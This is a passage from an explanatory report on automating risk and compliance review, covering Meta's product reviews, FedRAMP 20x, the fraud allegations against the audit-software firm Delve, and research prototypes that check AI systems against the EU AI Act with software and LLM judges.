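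How much the first point matters depends on how Meta built the system. Rules written by people don't simply copy old approvals, though Meta still chooses them. The claim that AI can't find new harms is too broad, as the first trial of Anthropic's testing tool Petri showed. But Petri runs the product it tests, while a questionnaire covers only risks that somebody has already thought of.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji also give an example that counts against human review. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved an internal policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. More human reviewers wouldn't have helped if they shared that standard. Having companies publish their risk assessments, as Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji propose, would address this problem better because outsiders could object to the standard itself.

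### How much depends on the questionnaire

Sorting projects by questionnaire is a form of triage. Like showing programmers fewer approval prompts, it can leave experts more time for each case, but it helps only if the risky projects reach them.

In a hypothetical example, teams propose 30,000 changes a year, of which 300 carry a serious risk. Under the old process, staff review every change and notice 70% of the serious risks, or 210. Under the new process, experts review only the 3,000 changes that a questionnaire flags, and notice 85% of the serious risks among them. To catch 210 as before, the experts need to see about 247 of the 300 risky changes, so the questionnaire must flag 82% of them. If it flags only 60%, the experts catch 153.

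The real threshold would be somewhat lower, because the automatic requirements would make some of the remaining changes safer. Meta would still need to know what share of risky projects its questionnaire sends to human reviewers to tell whether the new process is safer.

### What a fair comparison would measure

Protti's post doesn't give that share, nor does it report how many cases go to a person, how often the software is wrong, or how many harmful features got through before and after the change. Meta told NPR that it audits automated decisions, but it has published no figures on the results. One reason not to rely on its assurances alone is that in October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion over false public statements about its data privacy practices, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports.

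Simply comparing the results of the two kinds of review would be misleading, because people now get the hardest cases. If software misses a serious risk in 27 of 27,000 simple projects and people miss a serious risk in 30 of 3,000 difficult ones, people appear ten times worse, even though they might have done better than the software on either group.

Harm per launch can also mislead, because better reviews can lower it while total harm to users rises. Suppose Meta used to launch 20,000 changes a year and one in 1,000 caused serious harm, for a total of 20 harmful changes. If faster reviews allow 30,000 launches and the rate falls to 0.8 in 1,000, the total rises to 24.

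A fairer test would send the same random sample of projects through both processes, with neither side seeing the other's results. Anthropic did something similar when it gave its classifier the commands its testers had seen. A separate panel, with access to the working product as well as the questionnaire, would decide which risks were real. It would count missed risks and needless requirements, then check after launch whether the teams had done what they promised. Old launches that went wrong would be useful extra cases, though a language model's training data may include accounts of the famous ones.

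If the software wrongly clears one project in 1,000, the panel has to examine about 3,000 projects under the 3/*p* rule. At five hours each, that would be a year's work for seven or eight people, which Meta could easily afford.

### Who could demand the figures?

The British suicide-prevention charity Molly Rose Foundation and other signatories asked the regulator Ofcom to declare that mostly automated risk assessments don't normally meet the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient" (*Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act*, 2025). Ofcom was willing to let Meta use generative AI if the results met the standard, according to the foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025).

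Ofcom's position makes sense if it checks the results, because a company that wants a low risk rating can get one from its staff as easily as from software. The charity reports that none of the platforms whose children's risk assessments Ofcom covered rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm or depression. Many companies changed their risk levels after Ofcom challenged them. Ofcom's *tech firms' responses to our call for action to protect children* (2026) reports that Meta has agreed to notify the regulator after completing a risk assessment for a significant change. Ofcom can then request the assessment, but Meta first has to recognise that the change is significant.

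American states may learn more about what happens after launch. In August 2026 Meta agreed to a settlement of up to $17.1 billion with 52 attorneys general over harm to young users. If the court approves the deal, an independent auditor will assess Meta's compliance for five years (Bracy, *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*). The auditor will have access to staff, systems and raw data, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness. The settlement concerns protections for teenagers, not the risk review programme, and the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*).

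The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about users' posts, has asked for more openness about a related change, the use of AI to moderate posts. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues urge Meta to publish its tests of the AI models and call for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating. Their requests don't cover reviews of new products.

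The assessor under the FTC's order is better placed than any of these bodies on privacy, because it already receives the list of decisions every quarter. Under the order's timetable, one two-year assessment period ended in April 2025, while Meta was expanding automation, and the next runs until April 2027. The assessor could compare samples of decisions from the two periods.

It is less certain that the FTC could tighten the order in response. In 2023 a judge ruled that his court had no jurisdiction over the agency's attempt to do so, and Meta appealed, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. In November 2026 Meta was still arguing that the court, not the FTC, has authority over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The public also might not see the assessor's comparison. MLex's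 *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* describes a copy of the first assessment with whole paragraphs blacked out, including some that listed the documents the assessor had examined.

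## Security certification: FedRAMP 20x and the Delve allegations

Meta automates reviews of its own products and publishes little about the results. The US government is also moving a large review from people to software, but it publishes the rules and has outsiders check the software. The review is part of the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), under which companies show that their cloud services are secure enough for federal agencies to use. A cloud service, such as ChatGPT, runs on computers the provider manages, and customers use it over the internet.

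FedRAMP began in 2011 and lets many agencies reuse one assessment instead of each doing its own. According to the assessment firm Schellman, it certifies that a standard assessment took place, but each agency still decides whether to accept the risk.

### A thousand pages of prose

Under the older method, Rev5, a provider works through a catalogue of security measures, or "controls", from NIST. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* puts the number at 156 for low-risk services, 323 for moderate-risk and 410 for high-risk. The provider describes in prose how it meets each control. An independent assessor checks whether the description is true, and a government agency then decides whether to approve the service.

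The description often runs from 800 to more than 1,000 pages, according to *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025). At three minutes a page, an assessor would need 50 hours to read 1,000 pages before looking at any settings.

The text also goes out of date quickly, because engineers at a cloud company may change settings several times a day. Assessors test some controls every year but have to test others only once every three years. If a control on the three-year schedule stops working a month after its test, almost three years could pass before an assessor has to test it again.

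Approval was slow too. FedRAMP (2025) admitted that it had been "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when approvals were taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two. Only a little over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years.

### How FedRAMP 20x works

The government announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025 and piloted it. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that all providers could use it, and that applications under the old method would close after 11 June 2027. Certificates now come in four classes. Class A is a new entry level, and Classes B, C and D correspond roughly to the old low, moderate and high levels.

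The new method has five main steps:

1. The provider shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of what a secure service does.
2. It sets up software to check the indicators and supplies machine-readable evidence, meaning compliance data that other software can collect and check.
3. It repeats the checks at fixed intervals.
4. It treats a failed check as a security vulnerability, which it must track and deal with.
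5. An independent assessor examines all the indicators once a year.

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) listed 46 indicators under ten themes in early December, five of them optional for some classes. The number has changed several times. Teuscher worked with 51 in the first pilot, and AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* listed 63 at another stage. Some of the drop since then comes from merging indicators, such as combining four on staff training into one, so it doesn't mean that providers have less to do.

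Earlier attempts at automation had mostly produced the same documents faster. When FedRAMP proposed the first indicators in April 2025, it argued that this wasn't enough, because the law calls for automating the assessment itself. It wanted indicators that software could often mark "true" or "false" by reading the service's settings.

The rules FedRAMP (2026) published in June require a Class C provider to have at least two automated methods of checking each indicator. The provider must also supply six months of past results, or agree to collect them if the service is new. Class D requires four methods and 18 months of results.

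FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires Class B providers to check their machines and software at least every seven days, and Class C providers at least every three days. For anything that isn't a machine, such as a staff procedure, the limit is three months. These rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026. According to the consultancy InfusionPoints (2026), providers that miss the date will lose their certification unless they have a corrective plan by 7 March 2027.

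### Checking multi-factor login

One indicator concerns how people log in. Multi-factor login requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a physical security key, so a thief who has only the password can't get in. Some second factors are "phishing-resistant", which means an attacker can't use a fake login page to capture and reuse them.

Here is how the evidence might look for a moderate-risk service. The examples of evidence are illustrations, because providers choose their own checks.

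| | Older method | FedRAMP 20x, Class C |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Separate controls for administrators' accounts, other accounts, protection against replayed logins, and government identity cards | One indicator: passwordless login where feasible, otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant multi-factor login |
| Provider's evidence | Several paragraphs on the login policy, with screenshots of the settings | A file listing every account and its login method, and a scan of the logs for anyone who got in with only a password |
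| Assessor's work | Read the description, look at the settings and try a sample of accounts | Examine the settings and the code behind the checks, and find out whether they cover every account |
| Automated checks | At least monthly under the new rules | At least every three days |

Suppose the service has 1,200 accounts and an engineer forgets to turn on multi-factor login for one contractor. An assessor who checks 25 accounts at random has a 2% chance of picking the contractor's. Software that checks every account will find it within three days.

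The software will never find the account if it isn't on the list. The account might be missing because the contractor logs in through an old administration page that nobody connected to the main login system. The provider could then run the check about 120 times a year and get a perfect result every time. Repeating a check catches new faults quickly, but only if the check covers them.

This is the main reason to keep human assessors. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) tells them to examine the security measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots". For example, they verify that the provider has set the firewall rules it described for blocking unwanted network traffic, and they validate that the firewall blocks that traffic.

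The pilot rules, which FedRAMP has since replaced, were more explicit about coverage. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required assessors to determine whether the automated checks covered everything on the provider's list. It also barred assessors from recommending for or against approval, and left that decision to FedRAMP.

### Where true or false isn't enough

Software is well suited to checking login settings, but not other indicators, such as the one that requires a provider to review and demonstrate its executives' support for security. A Class C provider needs two automated methods for this indicator too. It could have software confirm that the board discussed security every quarter and that the security budget didn't fall, but both could be true at a company whose executives ignore their engineers' warnings.

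According to Teuscher's account, FedRAMP had a more modest aim in the first pilot. It wanted automated validation for at least 80% of requirements and accepted that people would check the rest by hand. Requiring two automated methods for everything may encourage providers to measure whatever is easy to count. The yearly assessor can object, but has to judge the executives' support much as an assessor would have under the old method.

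The new method is stronger on follow-up than most of the reviews in the earlier sections. A provider must treat a breakdown in its own checking, or a description that no longer matches the service, as a vulnerability. It can't leave a broken check switched off and keep reporting the old result.

FedRAMP also sets target times for reducing or removing a vulnerability. For Class C, the times for three of the four severity levels are:

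| Severity for agencies | Attack likely, reachable from the internet | Attack likely, not reachable from the internet | Attack unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (highest) | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| 4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| 3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |

However, under the rules, providers "should" meet these times but "must" run the checks on schedule. The provider also estimates each fault's severity. If it rates an exposed login fault as level 3 instead of level 5, its target moves from two days to 16. A provider could find every fault within three days and still leave some open for months, though agencies that read its reports might ask why.

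### Is the new method faster?

Teuscher led several submissions for a company in the 2025 pilot. One or two full-time engineers did the work, with help from AI tools. They gathered most of the evidence through automated connections and replaced the long written description with a machine-readable file. Teuscher concludes that 20x reduces cost and time to approval.

The report gives no measured approval times, though, and doesn't compare how many faults the two methods found. Teuscher had also worked for a vendor of compliance software. The small team could reuse evidence from earlier audits, which a company starting from nothing couldn't do. Rewriting existing documents can also be a lot of work. Schellman names machine-readable documentation as the biggest bottleneck for most providers that switch from the old method.

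Teuscher's most useful advice is about design. The team ran its vulnerability scanner without managing any operating systems, which removed a category of later security work. Building a simpler service in this way would have helped under the old method too.

FedRAMP completed 144 approvals in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with an average of about 27 a year over the previous 13 years. By the end of that year, the first 20x pilot had produced only 12 initial approvals from 26 submissions, so most of the increase must have come from processing applications faster under the old method.

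A better sign is the first Class C certificate under the full rules, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. FedRAMP opened Class C applications on 31 August 2026, and *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported Perplexity's certification on 3 November. FedRAMP's review therefore took at most about nine weeks, not counting the company's preparation time. By then, FedRAMP had also issued seven Class A certificates and 12 pilot certificates in Class B, and nearly 100 products had begun the process.

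### The priority track for AI

AI companies had a head start. In August 2025 FedRAMP (2025) began giving priority to chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. To qualify, a service had to:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and access based on a person's role;
- keep each customer's data separate, including anything a model learned from it;
- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's council of chief information officers;
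- be available through a government purchasing scheme;
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months.

ChatGPT Enterprise was the first service on the list. In the second pilot, FedRAMP could assess priority AI services itself instead of leaving this to a private firm. On 27 April 2026, about eight months after the priority track opened, OpenAI (2026) announced Moderate (now Class C) approval for ChatGPT Enterprise and for the platform that lets agencies build OpenAI's models into their own software. Agencies could then use GPT-5.5, the company's most powerful model at the time, in the approved environment.

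FedRAMP checks the security of the hosting, so its certificate provides very little evidence of how the model behaves. If a chatbot gives a veteran the wrong deadline for claiming a benefit, all 46 indicators can still be "true". The provider must log changes to its service and test them automatically, but it chooses the tests. A new version of a model could pass them and still be more likely than the old one to invent a legal rule.

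The security checks are still useful, because an agency that enters citizens' medical details into a chatbot needs to know who can read them. But an official who sees "FedRAMP certified" beside a product might wrongly assume that someone has also checked its answers. To find out how reliable those answers are, the agency would have to test the model on its own tasks or look for an outside evaluation like the ones some AI companies allow before release.

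### What a SOC 2 auditor is supposed to do

Private companies usually ask their suppliers for a SOC 2 report instead. This is a private auditor's report on a company's security controls, and the auditor must be a certified public accounting firm. A Type II report covers how the controls worked over a period, such as three months, not just how they looked on one day.

Different people should write different parts of it:

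| Part of the report | Who writes it |
|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Auditor |
| Statement that the company's information is accurate | Company |
| Description of the service and its security | Company |
| List of controls | Company, often with an adviser |
| Tests of each control, and their results | Auditor |

This division exists to protect auditor independence. US professional rules require auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance. They can't do management's work or argue the client's case. They must design their own tests, weigh the evidence and reach their own conclusions, because someone who set up a company's security has a reason to overlook its faults.

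Software can do much of the preparation without breaking these rules, including collecting settings, reminding staff about training and organizing the evidence. But it is a problem if the firm that sells the software also decides what the auditor will find.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software to help companies pass SOC 2 and similar audits. It raised $32 million in July 2025 and promised customers that AI agents would collect their evidence. In March 2026 an anonymous author at a client company accused Delve of supplying invented evidence and pre-written audit reports (deepdelver, *Delve*, 2026). The author had investigated with people at other client companies.

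According to deepdelver, Delve's forms came already filled in. A client could accept minutes of board meetings that had never happened, a standard list of ten risks and reports of three simulated security incidents. Many of the promised connections to other software were only places to upload screenshots. When some of deepdelver's colleagues hadn't completed their training or secured their laptops, Delve allegedly marked them as having passed.

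Delve also let clients publish a "trust page" about their security. The author's company could publish one before it had done any work, and the page listed data-recovery tests the company never ran.

The low price might have been a warning. Delve first asked for $15,000 and then settled for $6,000, which was also meant to cover a second certificate and a 200-hour penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. Even if the whole fee had gone to the test, it would have paid only $30 an hour and left nothing for an audit. The author's company says it received only an automated scan.

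The most serious allegation, made by Deepdelver, is that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before the auditors had seen any evidence, and that the auditors signed the reports without properly checking them. More than 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months had allegedly used one of two audit firms.

### Delve's denial

In late December 2025 several hundred clients received an e-mail saying that Delve had exposed a spreadsheet with links to their reports, and that the reports were fraudulent. Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, replied a few days later. The reply, which deepdelver reproduces, made these points:

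- Someone had sent clients an AI-generated e-mail containing false claims, and it didn't come from a credible source.
- Clients were in compliance, and the incident had no effect on the validity of their audit reports.
- Through human error, Delve had made one internal document public. It contained general customer information and links to draft audit reports, and Delve had revoked access to it immediately.
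- No outsider had gained access to Delve's platform, its connections to clients' systems or any database of sensitive data.
- Delve had strong access controls, reviewed its systems regularly and ran penetration tests every quarter. It was now tightening its sharing settings, adding reviews for documents open to outsiders and giving staff more training.

Kaushik also offered to speak to clients personally. In a later message, Delve again denied the claims about its audits. It also published an article about its process, saying that everything was "triple verified" and that "no two audit reports are the same". According to Deepdelver, Delve blamed jealous competitors.

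These replies answered the December e-mail. They came before the March article and so don't address its comparison of the leaked reports.

### How strong is the leaked evidence?

Much of the article is one dissatisfied customer's account, and the author is anonymous. The author admits that the company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate and kept quiet when it sent customers false answers. Outsiders can't easily check what happened on a sales call.

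The leaked files can be checked because deepdelver published them. They include 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of the reports, and another sentence appeared in 492, with the same grammatical mistake each time. Kaushik confirmed in reply that the exposed document linked to draft audit reports, which partly supports the leak's authenticity.

Shared wording is weak evidence by itself. Start-ups often use the same cloud services and security tools, so an honest auditor might well describe them in the same words. The shared conclusions are harder to explain. All 259 Type II reports said that the auditor couldn't test four of the controls because the relevant event had never occurred. If that is true, no client had reported a security incident, made a significant change to key staff or lost a customer.

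If each company had a 99% chance of going three months without losing a customer, the chance that all 259 did so would be 0.99²⁵⁹, or about 7%. If each had a 90% chance, it would be about one in 700 billion. These figures assume that the companies are independent, and an auditor might have meant only that no departing customer needed data deleted. But it is hard to believe that 259 separate investigations produced the same four answers, two of them with the same missing word.

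The files were drafts, however, so they might contain standard answers that an auditor would later replace with real ones. Yet deepdelver says that some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had supplied a description of its business. If the auditor then signed the draft unchanged, that would break the division of work between client and auditor. Clients could settle this by comparing their signed reports with the leaked drafts and asking the auditors for their working papers.

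### Who checks the checker?

| | FedRAMP 20x, Class C | SOC 2 under the profession's rules | Delve, as alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where evidence comes from | Automated checks of the live service, plus checks of staff procedures | The company's records, which the auditor tests | Pre-filled forms, screenshots and invented records |
| Who can inspect it | The assessor, FedRAMP and agencies | The auditor; customers see the finished report if the company shares it | Auditors who hardly looked; customers saw the report or the trust page |
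| Who pays the checker | The provider | The company | Clients bought a package from Delve, which sent nearly all of them to two firms |
| What happens when a check fails | The provider must treat it as a vulnerability, and FedRAMP can refuse certification | The auditor reports the failure, and customers decide what to do | Delve marked missing work as complete |

In both official schemes, the company being examined pays for the examination, so FedRAMP 20x doesn't remove that conflict of interest. Its assessors may advise the provider they are assessing, unless this is likely to compromise their objectivity. The draft rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers forbid such advice altogether. FedRAMP does have one safeguard that SOC 2 lacks. A government office that the provider doesn't pay reads the results and makes the decision.

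If the allegations about Delve are true, its arrangement made the auditors' conflict of interest much worse. An auditor who gets hundreds of clients through one software company risks losing all of them by failing one, instead of losing only the client that failed. Delve also had a reason to prefer lenient auditors, since it told customers that none of its clients had ever failed an audit.

Machine-readable evidence wouldn't prevent this kind of fraud by itself. Writing a program that always reports "true" is easier than forging convincing screenshots. An assessor could test for such a program by creating an account without multi-factor login and waiting three days. If the provider's results still showed no failure, the check would be either broken or fake.

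Automation helps more when one organisation receives all the results. SOC 2 reports are confidential and go to different customers, so few people had a reason to compare hundreds of them before the leak. FedRAMP receives a package from every provider that applies, and a simple program could search them for identical answers where the answers should differ.

FedRAMP's entry level, Class A, is more exposed to false reports. A company can apply with a SOC 2 Type II report from the past 12 months. It must submit the complete report, proof of the audit engagement and its own answers on seven indicators, including the one on login. An independent check of that package is optional, so a false SOC 2 report could get through unless FedRAMP's staff noticed it. The company would remain responsible for the accuracy of everything it submitted, even if a supplier like Delve had prepared it.

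## Proposals to turn legal duties into checks that run by software

FedRAMP can automate much of its security review because many of its requirements have a clear yes-or-no answer, such as whether an account has multi-factor login. Laws on AI require things like an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which a program can't verify by checking a setting. Several researchers nevertheless want to turn these laws into software checks that run before every release, or on every answer a system gives. Two lawyers go further and suggest that some rules shouldn't take effect until AI can do the compliance work. So far these ideas exist mostly as designs and small trials.

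### The Inspector and the Mechanic

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that people working by hand can't keep AI systems within the law at the speed required. One product may combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, with more training data than anyone could read. Developers also change it so often that it will probably have changed again by the time a compliance team finishes its assessment or an engineer fixes what the team found. They cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act accounts for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, but they think hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem even if companies could afford it.

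As with audits of frontier companies, speed matters less for things that seldom change, such as who has the authority to stop a release.

Marino and Lane would divide the work between two programs. The "Inspector" compares an AI system with the law and reports any breach. The "Mechanic" repairs the breach, for example by removing faulty training data and retraining the model. The two programs repeat this loop until the Inspector finds no breach. If they get stuck in the loop, a third program could pause the AI system.

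| Part | What it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Information for the Inspector | Complete, up to date and verifiable | A missing, old or false fact can hide a breach |
| The Inspector's method | Accurate and fast | A missed breach can harm people, a false alarm causes needless repairs, and a slow check describes a system that has since changed |
| The Inspector's report | Specific | The Mechanic has to know which dataset breaks which provision |
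| The Mechanic's tools | Able to repair any breach, at an acceptable cost to performance | Removing bias, for instance, can make a model less accurate |
| The repaired system | Ready for automatic release | Waiting for a person to test it would lose much of the speed |

Nobody has built this. Marino and Lane expect that some of the Mechanic's tools don't exist yet, and they say that verifying a supplier's data remotely is an unsolved problem. Existing Inspector-type programs either read documents or test models, but not both.

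Automatic release is the riskiest item in the table. Suppose the Inspector finds that a hiring tool favours men, and the Mechanic retrains it until the measured gap disappears. The new version might be worse at recognising foreign qualifications, which nobody measures, and it would go live without anyone reviewing it. The FDA's change control plans also let a company release updates without a new review, but only if the agency approved the changes and tests beforehand.

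Marino and Lane suggest letting an auditor or regulator run the Inspector while the developer runs the Mechanic, which would prevent the developer from quietly making the Inspector more lenient. But an outsider may see less of the system and so produce vaguer reports.

### From a legal article to a pass mark

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) present software that is closer to a working Inspector. It turns the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into 43 pass-or-fail checks. Some run before a release, some at release and some while the system is in use. The software files each result under the relevant article, so an assessor who wants evidence on human oversight can look up Article 14.

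Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, which includes resistance to attack. To test a chatbot for this, the company sends it a set of hostile prompts and counts the share it resists. It then needs a pass mark, which Paul and Nandy calculate as follows:

pass mark = the higher of *floor* and (*claimed level* − *tolerated drop*)

The claimed level comes from the company's own technical file, and the company also declares how large a drop it will tolerate. The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from an official standard once one exists.

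Suppose a company claims that its chatbot resists 96% of attacks and sets a tolerance of three percentage points below that. The pass mark is then 93%, which is above the floor of 90%. If a new version resists 184 of 200 attacks, or 92%, it fails, and the software blocks its release. If the company had claimed only 91%, the pass mark would have been the 90% floor, and the same version would have passed. A company can make the test easier by claiming less, so it matters a lot who sets the floor. With only 200 attacks, chance could also move the result by nearly four points in either direction.

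Other checks look for changes that a periodic review would miss. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, so new documents can change the answers even if the model stays the same. The Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, and it is unclear whether new documents count as one. Paul and Nandy's software takes a digital fingerprint of the collection at each assessment. If the fingerprint later changes, the check fails until someone reassesses the risks.

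Bias is harder to reduce to a test. The Act requires companies to examine their data for "possible biases", but a chatbot that writes free text doesn't accept or reject anyone, so there are no selection rates to compare. The software instead asks the chatbot the same question many times, changing only a detail about the user, such as age or income. It then compares eight features of the answers, including how cautious they are, how many disclaimers they contain and how often they give exact figures. The chatbot fails if any feature varies between groups by more than chance would explain.

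### A 72-hour audit in 18 hours

Paul and Nandy tried the software on two systems. One was a high-risk chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. The other wrote marketing text and had fewer legal duties. For comparison, a team of lawyers and engineers audited both by hand.

| | Advice chatbot | Marketing system |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the manual audit | 8 | 4 |
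| Number of those that the software also found | 8 | 4 |
| Hours for the manual audit | 72 | Not reported |
| Hours with the software | 18, including 14 of human review | Not reported |

One of the chatbot's problems shows why frequent checks are useful. The company rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks without reassessing the risks, and the share of test questions that drew made-up answers rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The software caught the first rebuild, whereas the company's usual quarterly manual audits could have missed the fault for weeks.

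The software saved 54 hours by collecting evidence. People still spent 14 hours judging the failures it flagged, so even if the rest of the audit took no time, the total would only fall from 18 hours to 14. The software also adds about 45 minutes to each release of the chatbot, which is a short delay if the company releases a new version every week.

The software found all 12 problems, which is encouraging, but with so few, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The comparison also covers only problems that the manual audit found, so the results would still match if there were a fault that neither the auditors nor the software's designers thought to look for. Paul and Nandy designed the checks themselves, based them on their own reading of the Act, and don't report how many of the software's warnings were false alarms.

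Paul and Nandy say the thresholds currently rest on expert judgement. Each threshold goes into the record with its justification, so an outsider can dispute it. The software doesn't determine whether a system is high-risk or cover the company's wider quality management. They warn of "misplaced confidence", because passing means only that the system met the criteria someone wrote into the software.

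### A score for every answer

In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) proposes "governance from metrics", which checks a system's answers while people are using it. A company would measure compliance continuously, much as it already measures how quickly its website responds. An LLM judge reads each answer and scores it from 0 to 1 on criteria such as privacy or transparency.

The company gives each criterion a weight, and the weights add up to one. If *w* is a criterion's weight and *s* its score, the overall score is

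*S* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Each criterion also has a minimum. An invented example shows why an average alone isn't enough:

| Criterion | Weight | Score | Weight × score | Minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 | 0.7 | Pass |
| Human oversight | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0.7 | Pass |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.7 | Fail |
| Overall | 1.0 | | 0.825 | | Fail |

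The model may be giving away personal data despite its respectable overall score of 0.825. With a privacy score of zero, it would still average 0.745. Because of the minimum, Dussert's software would stop sending this kind of request to the model and flag it for investigation.

Before a model goes into use, it has to pass a set of tests and a person has to approve it. If its scores later fall too far, the software suspends it. Dussert has released the software but hasn't yet tested on live data whether it detects a gradual decline.

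The approach depends on the judges, so Dussert tested four small models that run on a laptop, because a company may not want to send private conversations to an outside service. The test used 49 sample answers, each with four yes-or-no questions on one criterion, such as whether it stated its limits. Dussert compared the judges' replies with an answer key, and also changed the order of the questions, which shouldn't affect the result.

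| Judge | Agreement with the key, original order | Reversed order | Mixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

On the privacy questions, mixing the order cut Phi-4-mini's agreement with the key from 77.5% to 52.5%, about what a coin toss would achieve. Because each criterion has only about ten cases, Dussert puts the margin of error for such figures at 15 percentage points or more. The ranking of the judges is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly clear that none of them is reliable enough to decide alone whether a company is obeying the law.

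The judges' explanations were of little help. In some, the judge described a violation but then marked the answer as compliant. Mistral's explanations matched its scores 93% of the time, but its replies to the test questions were hardly better than guesses, so an auditor who read a few of its well-argued verdicts could easily be falsely reassured.

Judges also disagreed with one another, in the most extreme case scoring the same answer 0.0 and 1.0. Dussert's software treats a large disagreement as a sign that the law may be unclear on that point, and passes the case to a person. This is a sensible way to choose cases for human review, but it could still overwhelm the reviewers. If the judges disagreed on 5% of the advice chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, people would have to settle 600 cases a day, taking 30 hours at three minutes each. The software also doesn't pass on cases where all the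 judges make the same mistake, because they agree.

Dussert got the best results by giving each criterion to the judge that had done best on it. This panel agreed with the key 72.6% of the time, compared with 69.1% for the best single judge across all three orders. But Dussert used the same 49 answers to choose the judges and to score the panel, so part of that lead is probably luck.

### Larger judges and narrower questions

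Small models that run on a laptop are a weak test of automated checking. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) used a much larger model, GPT-5.4, to judge a contest for AI assistants that answer questions about the AI Act. For each of 110 questions, experts had listed up to five specific points that a good answer should contain. The model only had to mark each point as present or missing and assess whether the tone was suitable.

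A human reviewer checked 50 of these decisions and agreed with every one. In two of the 50, the judge gave a different answer when it repeated the task, so the reviewer could have agreed with only 48. Either result is far better than that of Dussert's judges, though the questions were also much easier to settle. The reviewer may also have been more likely to agree if they could already see the judge's decision.

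An answer's agreement with a list of points doesn't show that it is right about the law. One question asked whether a system that only removes duplicates is high-risk when it serves a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. The experts wanted a clear "no", and the judge failed the assistants in 45 of 48 gradings, typically because they had said "not necessarily". That is arguably the better answer, because a system that profiles people can't use the exemption. The judge applied the criterion as written, so any fault lay in the criterion, which Virgolin and colleagues accept may partly reflect the preference of the person who wrote it.

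Judging whether a whole system complies is harder. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 120 model-written extracts from the technical files of fictional high-risk systems. Three people with legal training rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each system was to comply with one article of the Act. Ten models then did the same. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the experts' median rating on 113 of the 120 extracts. Others were too lenient. For example, o3 mini gave a higher rating than the experts on 54% of the extracts and a lower one on only 2%.

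All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the experts' disagreements limit what a better score would show. Their agreement was 0.65, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. One credit-scoring system received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The test also covers only documents, which may describe safeguards that a company doesn't have.

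### Can software apply a vague duty?

The lawyers' ratings of 1, 5 and 5 could support either side of the argument about vague duties. Critics can say that if trained people disagree this much, the law has no single answer for software to find. Marino and Lane concede that real grey areas would threaten their whole approach. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) expects AI to push the cost of compliance work close to zero, except for ambiguous rules and duties that require people to deal with one another, such as review by a company's board.

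Paul and Nandy would reply that human auditors choose thresholds too, but don't write them down. An auditor who calls a chatbot's robustness "appropriate" has some standard in mind, but another auditor may have a different one. A written threshold is at least the same for everyone who uses it, and a regulator can object to it.

There is good reason to write down the pass mark for a software check, but that doesn't settle who should choose it. If a company picks its own pass mark, a pass shows only that the company met its own standard. A pass means more if a regulator, court or standards body has set the mark, but Europe's official standards for the AI Act are late, and the choices involved are hard.

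Even a precise-sounding rule can leave room for interpretation. Staff at the company with the advice chatbot reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the software flagged this as far too few to detect a 5% drop in quality. Someone has to decide whether the law requires staff to find at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of answers or to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points. About 60 answers would be enough for the first, by the 3/*p* rule, while the second could take about 380.

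### Companies can aim for the test

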